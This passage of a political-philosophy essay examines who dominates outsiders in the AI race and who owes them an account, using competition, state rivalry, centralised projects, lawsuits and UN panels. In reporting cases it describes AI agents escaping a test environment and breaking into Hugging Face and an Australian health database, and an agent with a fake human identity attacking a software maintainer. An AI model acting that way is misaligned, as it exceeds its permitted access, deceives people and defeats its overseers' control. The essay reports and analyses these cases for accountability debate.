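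Taylor's own argument suggests that outsiders lack both consent and a way out. Nien-hê Hsieh, another political philosopher, argued that workers who cannot easily leave a job need a say in how the firm treats them. Taylor prefers to make leaving easier, since powerful unions and regulators may become dominators themselves, but he accepts giving workers a say where competition is very hard to establish. He also compares accepting a manager's orders to ordering the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The chef can decide only which sushi to serve, and you expected to enjoy the meal and could have eaten elsewhere. The nurse agreed to nothing comparable and cannot opt out, so even a republican who celebrates markets has reason to want her to have a say.

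Competition does protect her in other ways. If her clinic buys a model to read scans, it can change suppliers when the terms get worse. More importantly, having several strong developers makes it harder for any one of them, or for a government that controls it, to use AI to coerce her country, because the others might help Zambia resist. Competition can therefore protect outsiders from the deliberate use of concentrated power against them, but not from a model that a developer released too early.

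Competition law can both help and harm the same person. It bars developers from fixing prices, which helps an electrician in Ohio who pays for a chatbot. But it may also discourage developers from agreeing to test their models for longer, and he bears the risk if those models are unsafe.

### A more dangerous race with no dominator

In one hypothetical world, a single cautious developer has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a second, the same five developers together create the 9.6% risk. In a third, 200 small developers each have a 0.1% chance, and if their risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18.1%.

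If imposing a risk can be a way of dominating, the single developer is the clearest dominator. In the second world, each of the five developers may dominate the nurse, and they may be able to form a team. The 200 developers in the third world have almost no chance of coordinating, and each adds so little risk that it may not change her options in a way that matters to her, which Pettit requires for interference. The nurse is in six times as much danger in the third world as in the first, yet on the agent-centred view nobody seems to dominate her there.

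The third world is less fanciful than it sounds, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can adapt it and release the result.

An agent-centred republican can accept this result, because domination and danger are separate harms, and someone can escape domination yet be worse off overall. Ingham and Lovett mention a similar response to the discretion that officials have under any government, without endorsing it. Republicans could concede that this discretion involves some domination, and weigh freedom from domination against goods such as flexibility and efficiency. But Ingham and Lovett also hold that an idea of freedom should help us decide in practice which arrangements are better. If we used theirs alone to guide AI policy, we might conclude that the leading developers should be broken up into firms too small to coordinate, however dangerous that was.

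Alternatively, we could count each developer as a separate dominator, so that a more crowded race would bring more domination. This is a good reply for a race among a few large companies, each of which adds a noticeable risk, but it is much less convincing for the 200 developers. Counting them all would mean that someone can dominate by adding a risk too small for the victim to care about, and then every driver would be a dominator again.

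A structural view avoids the awkward result more easily. It implies that splitting up the industry would not improve the nurse's standing, because she has no say over the risk whether one developer creates it or 200 do. But a single all-powerful developer would be worse in at least one respect, since it could threaten her on purpose and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. The structural view has difficulty explaining why this is worse. Gädeke could say that such a developer's power is more robust, but that explanation depends on what an agent is able to do, as the agent-centred republican argues.

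A few companies lead the field now, so the second reply is enough in their case. If open-weight models come to pose most of the danger, republicans will have to either admit that domination is a minor part of the nurse's problem or adopt a structural view.

### Rival states and the countries between them

Companies compete for customers, but states can also hurt one another. Andreas Schmidt gives the example of two gunslingers who dominate each other even though their power is equal, and he uses this idea of mutual domination to argue for gun control. Pettit has a similar worry about reciprocal power, where people protect themselves by being able to hit back. Taylor reports that Pettit thinks this may reduce domination but will never eliminate it.

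Whether the United States and China dominate each other in this way depends on what would happen after an attack. A gunslinger who shoots first has nothing more to fear from his victim, but a state that used AI to shut down the electricity grid of a nuclear-armed rival could expect retaliation, so it could not act with impunity. Secure retaliation is a crude check, but it doesn't depend on the attacker's goodwill. Schmidt's description would fit much better if one side's AI became able to disable the other's defences before the other side could respond.

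*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang, bases a policy on such fears. They expect that if a state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage it, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. They think the threat could deter states from trying, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The philosopher Andreas Schmidt would probably consider this mutual domination, though of a kind that guards against the worse outcome of a single state dominating all the others.

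Deterrence gives the electrician some protection, since his government can retaliate against an attack on Ohio, although he doesn't decide when it will. Zambia can't retaliate against either power. Its position is like the one Gaus would be in if a second general had kept missiles to deter the first. The two generals might be safer from each other, but Gaus would be within range of both. Bryan would have to count both as dominators, since nobody monitors what either does with his missiles.

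Deterrence could also hurt Zambians directly, for instance if malware meant for a Chinese data centre spread to the banks they use. The rivals are equals, so neither has to defer to the other, but that would not help Zambians.

Rivalry between great powers has sometimes helped countries like Zambia. In the 1970s China financed and built a railway from Zambia to the Tanzanian coast after Western governments and the World Bank had declined to. Today Zambia could turn to Chinese AI models if American companies offered it bad terms. That gives it some bargaining power as a customer, as long as both sides want its business. But buying from a Chinese company like Moonshot would not protect Zambians from a mistake by OpenAI.

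### One project or many

If a crowded race is dangerous, one remedy is to have fewer developers, or only one. The table compares an open race with two ways of centralising development.

| Arrangement | Who could interfere with outsiders | Who would have to answer, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | Each developer, mostly by adding risk | Each developer, under its own country's laws; nobody answers for the total |
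| Single national or corporate project | The project and whoever controls it, through carelessness or on purpose | A national project answers to its own country's institutions, a corporate one to its owners and regulators |
| International body that builds AI itself | The body and any states strong enough to direct it | The body, to its member states |

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. A single project has advantages. It would have no domestic rivals to hurry it, it could bring the best safety researchers together, and a government might find one set of model weights easier to guard than five. People would also know whom to blame for a disaster.

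Those advantages help the nurse only if the project uses its freedom from domestic rivals to be careful. The commission wanted a project that would win a race against China, and such a project might hurry as much as the companies do. China might also respond with a larger project of its own.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought that centralising development could either reduce or intensify racing, and either improve or weaken security. They opposed it mainly because it would concentrate power. Several projects can check one another and the government, whereas the leaders of a single project might face very little resistance. Ingham and Lovett's company town is a small-scale example of this risk. A sole AI supplier could cut off the nurse's clinic, or her whole country, for any reason it liked.

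The electrician might prefer a national project to the present race, because Congress could question its leaders and he could vote against a president who ran it badly. But a project on this scale would probably be very secret, which would weaken both checks. The nurse would have no vote on it. A private monopoly looks worst for both of them, since it would have the same concentrated power and would owe them even less.

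An international body could give Zambia a formal place. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere except in a single institution supported by its member states. This would end the race instead of shifting it from companies to states. The institution would also spread the benefits among its members, which neither of the other arrangements does by design.

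But the consortium would be a monopoly, leaving countries with no alternative, so whether it dominated them would depend on who controlled it. Republicans don't object to a powerful state if the people under it control it on equal terms, and a defender could apply the same standard to the consortium. Existing institutions suggest that equal terms would be hard to get. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy, so Zambia has very few, and the United States alone can block the most important decisions. If Washington and Beijing ran the consortium in the same way, neither would need to fear the other rushing ahead, but the nurse would be subject to a joint power fully able to coordinate. On the agent-centred view, she could be safer but more dominated than she is now.

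An international body might instead supervise several developers without building anything itself. The nurse's clinic could still change suppliers, and no single project would have overwhelming power. The body could also limit the total risk, which nobody does in an open race. If it set the limit at 2.5%, each of five developers could add about 0.5%, and a sixth could join only if the others reduced their own risk, so new competitors would no longer add to the total. But this assumes that inspectors could measure each developer's risk accurately enough to divide it up. METR had trouble estimating the pace of one company that had invited it in, which suggests that inspectors can't do this yet.

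## Who owes outsiders an account

An international supervisor might one day make developers answer to people like the nurse in Zambia, but for now she can turn only to existing companies and governments. Which of them owes her an account depends on whose power she is under, if anyone's. It also depends on what owing an account means, which people easily confuse with being to blame or having a duty to help.

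### Accounts, blame and duties to help

The treasurer of a football club shows its members the books every year, even if nobody suspects her of anything. If the books are wrong, the members can vote her out. She is accountable to them, which means they can demand information, judge it by a standard and impose consequences. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that both sides must broadly accept the standard and each other's place in the relationship, so a state that bombs another to "hold it accountable" is only using force.

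Blame is a judgement that someone has done wrong, and it can exist separately from owing an account. An honest treasurer owes an account of the money despite having done nothing wrong. A thief whom nobody can catch is to blame but answers to nobody. Political responsibility, in Iris Marion Young's sense, is a duty to help change an unjust structure that one takes part in. For example, drivers who use a dangerous junction might have a duty to campaign for traffic lights, although none of them has driven badly.

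A company can explain itself without being accountable. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this answerability, and reserve "accountability" for explanations that can lead to consequences such as a correction or a penalty. If a developer publishes a safety report with every model, a nurse can read it, but nothing follows if she finds it unconvincing.

Accountability also comes after the fact, and Grant and Keohane contrast it with checks and balances, which can prevent an abuse. An American president's veto is a check on Congress, whereas impeachment holds a president to account afterwards. Fear of later consequences may make people careful, but this works badly for catastrophes. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might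 be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company that had done so much damage could not compensate its victims, and many of them might be dead. Outsiders therefore need someone who can stop a release as well as someone who can punish the company later.

### Who is entitled to ask

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who may call the powerful to account. Under the delegation model, it is the people who gave them their power, as shareholders give power to managers. Under the participation model, it is the people their decisions affect. These are roughly the same people in a national election, so the difference seldom matters there. Developers' decisions affect the nurse, but she never gave them power, so she may call them to account only under the participation model.

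The participation model gives her a claim, but it gives one to almost everybody. As Grant and Keohane point out, anyone who buys petrol would be entitled to take part in OPEC's deliberations. The idea of domination could narrow this group, because a republican can say that the powerful owe an account to people under their unchecked power, not to everyone their actions affect. That would not settle every case, since Bryan thinks OPEC does dominate people, but it would exclude someone whose only complaint is that a company has discontinued a product she likes.

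Grant and Keohane also list seven ways to hold organisations accountable in world politics. Most give the nurse very little recourse against an AI developer.

| Mechanism | Who can use it on a developer | What the nurse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Its directors and managers, over their own staff | Nothing |
| Supervisory | Its home government | Ask her own government to complain to that one |
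| Fiscal | Any public body that funds it | Nothing |
| Legal | Courts with power over it | Sue abroad, if a court will hear her and she can pay |
| Market | Investors and customers | Refuse a product that she may not use anyway |
| Peer | Other developers and evaluators | Nothing directly |
| Public reputation | Journalists, campaigners and their audience | Speak out, and hope that people elsewhere listen |

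The accountability mechanisms mostly serve people who already have some power. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at outsiders' expense. Public criticism can put pressure on firms with well-known brands, as when activists in the late 1990s attacked Nike over conditions in its suppliers' factories, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. A campaign could embarrass OpenAI, whose chatbot is widely known, more easily than a developer that sells its models only to other businesses.

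### If only agents dominate

On the agent-centred view, each developer answers for its own power. Philip Pettit argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that a company can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and can act on that judgement. A developer deciding whether to release a model meets all three conditions.

If only individuals can be held responsible, a badly run company can do terrible harm for which nobody answers. Pettit's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left a Belgian port in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the criminal case collapsed because prosecutors could not attribute enough of the fault to any one senior person.

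A developer would therefore owe the nurse an account of the dangers it foresaw, the tests it ran, and any precautions it skipped because a rival was close behind. It could not refuse on the grounds that other companies are just as careless. Its home government would have to answer for leaving that power unchecked. When the US federal government obstructs state laws that might restrain OpenAI, it also helps sustain the company's power, much as Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act sustained the power of slaveholders.

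Together, these accounts don't cover the whole race. In the example of five developers that each create a 2% risk, each would answer for its own 2%, but nobody would answer for the combined 9.6% or for how each developer's haste makes the others hurry.

Unorganised agents may have a duty to fill this gap by forming a body that can answer for them. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held described three strangers who find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him together, but they disagree about how to do it, and he dies. Perhaps none of them is to blame for failing to carry out a rescue they never agreed on, but Held thought they could still be to blame for failing to form a group that could decide. Pettit argues that people can encourage a loose group to organise by treating it as answerable before it fully is, as parents do with children to help them become answerable.

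The leading developers are more like Held's strangers than like strangers who have never thought of a rescue. Their heads have said that the pace is too fast, but the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure it. An agent-centred republican could say that the developers owe outsiders at least a procedure for settling such disagreements. The republican would also want someone to control the resulting body, because a single controller brings its own dangers.

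Competition law gives the companies a reason to be cautious about coordinating. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a suit that accuses four of them of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. Customers can thus try to hold the developers accountable for going too slowly, while outsiders have no comparable right to complain that they are going too fast. The legal obstacle is real, but it does not excuse the companies from trying to coordinate, because they could ask their governments for an exemption.

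Sometimes there is nobody to organise. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. One agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. It had a made-up human identity, and the person running it could not be identified, so the only identifiable actor was a program that cannot be sued or feel remorse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that nobody can be held accountable in arrangements like this, however hard people try, until someone changes the arrangement itself. A government could change it by requiring operators to register. If open-weight models come to pose most of the danger to the nurse, her complaint will increasingly be against whoever could have made such rules and didn't.

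### Through the nurse's own state

Republicans who write about international politics would mostly have the nurse hold the Zambian government to account, and have that government confront OpenAI or the US government on her behalf. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit describes a world in which every people has a state that represents it, and no outside body dominates that state. He includes multinational companies among the possible dominators, along with other states and international agencies. In his model, weak states protect themselves partly by banding together and partly by contesting stronger states' actions in international bodies.

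In *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2010), Cécile Laborde focuses more on the rules of the international order, which can keep a weak state weak even when nobody is bullying it. In AI development, likewise, Zambia may be free to complain about a model but lack the experts to say what is wrong with it.

The great advantage of going through states is that they already have courts, diplomats and seats at international meetings. Grant and Keohane would warn that this approach may also widen the gap between rich and poor countries. A democratic government responds to its own voters, who may benefit from something that endangers foreigners. If the electrician in Ohio persuades his representatives to protect him from hasty releases, he will probably protect the nurse too, since the same model could harm both. But she may be worse off if they do what he asks when he wants to keep jobs in a local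 data centre.

Her own government might not care. It might prefer cheap access to foreign models and promise not to make trouble in return. Pettit's model would then protect Zambia's independence without protecting her, so she would need a way to complain that didn't depend on her government's support.

### If practices can dominate

Structural views spread responsibility much more widely. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young proposed the social connection model, in which anyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing those processes, even if they have broken no rule. Blaming the worst culprits doesn't relieve everyone else of this responsibility, and because no one can change a structure alone, people can meet it only by acting with others.

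That could leave a person with more duties than they can fulfill, because most of us contribute to many injustices. Young suggested four considerations for deciding what to do. The first is power, meaning how much influence someone has over the process, and the second is privilege, meaning how much they gain from it. The third is interest, which gives victims a role because they often understand the problem best and have the strongest reason to keep working at it. The fourth is collective ability, which depends on whether people already belong to a group, such as a union or a church, through which they could act together.

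In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Dorothea Gädeke argues that this model and its main rivals are not sensitive enough to power, and worries that people may reproduce domination in the name of justice. Suppose we gave the task of protecting outsiders to whoever could do it best. That would probably be the developers, who might set up a generous fund for victims, decide who qualified, and close it when they chose. The nurse would be better protected but just as dependent on them.

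Gädeke argues that dominators, dominated people and peripheral agents all help to reproduce domination by occupying their positions in it, so they share a political responsibility to undermine those positions rather than merely use them well. This is separate from any moral responsibility they have for how they act in the meantime. Bystanders, who have no part in the structure, have only a limited duty to support the struggle against domination.

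The AI race may have almost no bystanders. A subsistence farmer with no pension and no phone does nothing to sustain the race, but a catastrophe could still reach him, which makes him an outsider. He would then be among the dominated if anyone is. Gädeke's scheme would give him a duty to help change the structure, although he has hardly any means of doing so. It seems sensible that the duty should shrink with a person's means, and Young's consideration of power would have that effect.

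In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), Maeve McKeown argues that powerful agents and ordinary people have different kinds of responsibility, not just different amounts. Powerful agents are morally responsible, and so open to blame, when they could remedy an avoidable injustice and don't. Ordinary people have a political responsibility, much of which consists in putting pressure on the powerful. On her view, a government that could impose binding rules on every developer in its territory but declined to would be at fault.

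### From the developer to the user

These differences become clearer if we follow the chain that leads to a new model.

The views agree most about the developer, which holds whatever power there is over outsiders, profits from the release, and has the information. Agent-centred republicans want it to submit to checks. Gädeke would ask for more, because a company could accept every existing check while lobbying to keep the right to decide what counts as safe. The developer would have to undermine its own position by helping to create rules that transfer that decision to others, even if it thought it would decide better itself.

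A chip maker endangers nobody directly, but on the agent-centred view it is responsible for helping others hold uncontrolled power, and it mainly owes outsiders an account of whom it supplies and on what terms. Young's considerations increase its responsibility, because Nvidia greatly influences the pace of development, gains from it whoever wins, and is one of so few makers of advanced chips that they could act together relatively easily. Nvidia is accountable for the models it builds itself in the same way as any other developer.

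Investors push in the same direction, but less visibly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years, and argue that capital on this scale is a bet on speed. A large fund can ask who in the company can stop a release, and refuse to invest without an answer. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares can't do that, though she can write to the fund. It would be odd to say that she owes the nurse an account, because she has no power over anyone that she could be called to explain. On Young's view, she still has a reason to write.

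Engineers normally answer to their employer, not to outsiders. If they skip a test they know is important, they are to blame on any of these views. On the structural views, engineers who do their jobs well may also have a duty to outsiders. They are scarce, they know what goes wrong, and they already talk to one another, so a few dozen who refused to work on a rushed release might delay it. That is a lot to ask of people who could lose their jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each important decision leave a record naming its owner. A supervisor would read the full record, while the public summary would leave out the names of those who objected. Protecting objectors in this way makes the engineers' duty easier to carry out and leaves them with less excuse for saying nothing.

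The home government has more power than any company on its territory. It owes the electrician an account because it is his elected government, and he can vote it out. What it owes the nurse is more controversial. An agent-centred republican could say it must not leave her exposed to private power that it alone can check, and must answer to her state if it does. McKeown would blame it for every avoidable part of her danger. In practice, as Grant and Keohane observe of powerful democracies, only other states' disapproval and its own reputation regularly constrain how it treats foreigners, and it can ignore both if its public doesn't mind.

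On the agent-centred view, an ordinary user owes outsiders no account because she holds no power over them. On Young's view, though, a woman in Leeds who uses a chatbot to plan meals shares a small political responsibility, which she might meet by joining a consumer group that favours developers with better safety records. Gädeke would add that switching brands does little if it only changes which company decides what is safe. The nurse might use the same chatbot, but she has even less influence and much more at stake, so nobody could fairly reproach her for leaving the campaigning to people with more time.

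On the structural views, therefore, many more people have duties, but hardly any more must answer to outsiders. Most users and small investors have duties that no outsider could enforce.

### Duties without blame

In her foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objected to the book's treatment of blame. Young thought that blame makes people defensive and turns attention to the past. Nussbaum replied that if a person has a responsibility to do something about an injustice and does nothing, that person is guilty of neglecting it once enough time has passed. Otherwise, she argued, people would always have a task ahead of them and never be at fault for not having done it already.

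Nussbaum's objection is a good one, but it applies most strongly to the powerful. Young leaves it largely to each person to choose which injustices to work on and how, so we can seldom say that the woman in Leeds had failed by a certain date. She may have spent her evenings working for a food bank instead. But a government has plainly failed if it has known about a gap in its safety law for five years and done nothing. McKeown also wants blame to apply to the powerful, and Gädeke can accept the objection too, because she keeps moral responsibility alongside political responsibility.

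Young may still be right that blame makes people defensive. When California sued OpenAI over a hacking incident in November 2026, a spokesman complained that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab had identified. But he also listed reports and safeguards the company had produced since the incident. This suggests that a company can resent blame and still improve, though it doesn't show how much the fear of blame contributed.

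The other worry is that if everyone shares responsibility, no one in particular will have to answer for what happens. Writers on computing call this the problem of many hands. Nguyen and colleagues list it among four recurring barriers to accountability, along with blaming bugs, blaming scapegoats, and claiming the benefits of a technology while disclaiming liability for it. They add that some organisations find the confusion useful and work to maintain it. A structural theory could easily help such organisations. An executive might say that society as a whole sustains the race, which is true on Young's account, without explaining the company's own part in it.

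Young's defenders can reply that people can share a responsibility to change a structure while particular people answer for particular tasks. Citizens share responsibility for having honest courts, and they meet it partly by appointing judges, each of whom answers for her own conduct. The shared duty towards outsiders would likewise include creating posts whose holders must answer to those outsiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues' record of decisions is one way to do this, since they insist that the owner be an identifiable person and not a committee.

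Naming one person risks making them a scapegoat. Their proposal tries to avoid this by judging the decision rather than its outcome. A reviewer would ask whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. Someone who had done both could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but someone who had brushed a warning aside could not. The reviewer would also examine the conditions under which the person worked, which is essential in the AI race because an executive may answer every warning honestly and still write, truthfully, that the company would lose its place if it waited.

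### One defendant or five

Two lawsuits filed within four days of each other in November 2026 show how far existing law can hold developers to account. Both draw on an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

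California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His suit treats the matter as agent-centred republicans would, as one company's misuse of its own power. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, endangering people so much that it has become a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. That supports a charge of negligence more than one of malice, and negligence is enough for a risk to count as dominating in Maheshwari and Nyholm's sense.

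All three parts of accountability are present. The standards come from California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's investigators obtained information that the public did not have. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to them more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The possible consequences include court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both entities, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to matter to OpenAI. If it counted every person OpenAI allegedly misled, the total could be enormous. The court orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more than the penalties.

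OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is a poor defence, because its rivals' conduct doesn't excuse its own. It is a stronger objection to a remedy that targets only OpenAI. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability works only if sanctions fall fairly consistently on everyone who violates the standard. If a court slowed OpenAI alone, its rivals might hurry to take its customers, and the nurse might be no safer.

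The November 12 suit avoids this problem by naming five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, ask a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the complaint calls unlawful include using AI to improve AI without limit and trying to build artificial general intelligence. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

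The plaintiffs don't have to show that the five companies form a team. They can accuse each of breaking the same law and ask for the same order against all of them. Such an order would bind all five at once, which the companies have not managed to do themselves, so none would lose ground to the other four by obeying. The companies also would not be agreeing with their competitors, which should reduce the risk from competition law. But the order would not bind Moonshot or Mistral, and it would leave out Amazon, which is not a defendant.

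The suit also shows how poorly the law fits an outsider's complaint. A private plaintiff can sue under California's unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's supreme court accepted roughly this kind of loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the argument is credible. But it means the four nonprofits have to contest a possible risk of human extinction by claiming a loss of their own staff time.

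Neither suit fully tests the structural view. Both accuse companies, and neither names the US government. Even a permanent freeze would not give outsiders a say in when to lift it. The suit against five developers comes closer because it challenges the practice of letting companies continue until something goes wrong, whereas California objects to how one of them has proceeded. Freezing all new models is also a very blunt remedy, and a judge may well think Congress should make that decision. Swenson notes that the Democrats who had just won control of Congress were stressing the need to regulate AI, so the electrician's vote may turn out to be a stronger check than it seemed.

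### What a foreigner gains

If either suit makes the models safer, the nurse will benefit too, but the plaintiffs have no obligation to consider her. Bonta acts for the people of California, and the nuisance law he relies on protects rights that a community shares. A Californian court is unlikely to extend that protection to Lusaka. He asks for restitution of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, but she may never have paid it anything. He could also settle on terms that protect only Californian consumers.

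The nonprofits speak for the public more broadly, but the nurse didn't choose them and can't dismiss them. Grant and Keohane note that campaign groups answer mainly to their members and donors, and that they can be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell wanted to sink in the Atlantic contained 5,000 tonnes of oil, and had to admit after a damaging campaign that the figure was far too high. A republican would say that the nurse is lucky to have such advocates in the same way that slaves are lucky to have a kind master.

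She gains most from the information. Once investigators establish that a company disclosed only a third of its incidents, a journalist or an official in Zambia can use that fact as easily as anyone in San Francisco. The nonprofits' complaint also lists harm abroad, including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Australians are not plaintiffs, but their government can now ask OpenAI about the breach, and other governments can ask whether something similar happened to them.

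The nurse might be able to sue on her own behalf, as Zambian villagers have done. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed more than 1,800 of them to sue the British mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine at Chingola, partly because they were unlikely to get a fair hearing at home without money or experienced lawyers. The company settled in 2021 without admitting liability. But the villagers could identify the polluted river and the mine upstream of it. The nurse has suffered no harm yet, and if a payment network failed, she might struggle to show whose model was involved. The precedent would help her most if investigators had traced a disaster to one developer, and least if she were challenging the race among developers as a whole.

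The electrician is also better placed here. By Boone's count, at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot, and the electrician could press Ohio's attorney general to bring a case like California's.

### What the United Nations adds

Zambia does have a seat in the United Nations General Assembly, which set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others.

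The panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face incident, only two months after OpenAI announced the attack. It found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, 2026). It also warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries, which is the nurse's complaint. Without the panel, she would have to rely on OpenAI, evaluators whom OpenAI admitted, or an American prosecutor. The panel's findings need no approval from the UN or its members, and they are available to every government, as UN secretary-general António Guterres said of its July report (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

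The panel's reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may tell governments what is going wrong but not what to do about it. It cannot demand a company's records, and its remit excludes military AI, which accounts for a large part of the rivalry between states. The panel itself said in July that by the time the evidence is clear enough to act on, it may be too late.

The Dialogue might supply standards. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants at the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, asked for concrete measures instead of abstract ethics. It also reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said there that AI was too consequential for a few to shape. The second meeting is in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to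 the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says that its co-chairs, from South Korea and the small Caribbean state of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also seek "common understandings on priority areas" among governments, in time for a UN review that September. That will be difficult because, as the first co-chairs reported, governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

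Of Grant and Keohane's three requirements, these bodies provide a fair amount of information, the beginnings of a standard and no sanctions. Grant and Keohane thought in 2005 that sanctions were the weak point of accountability in world politics, because only the powerful could impose them. Here, the two states that could punish a leading developer are the ones racing. But Grant and Keohane also thought that information was the easiest part to improve. Zambia and other countries without a developer could use the New York meeting to press for a rule that a company must promptly tell a foreign government when its agents have broken into systems on that country's territory. Compliance would hardly slow any developer down, so rivalry gives them little reason to resist the rule. A company that kept quiet would then have broken a known standard, and the nurse's government could ask it about that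 specific violation.
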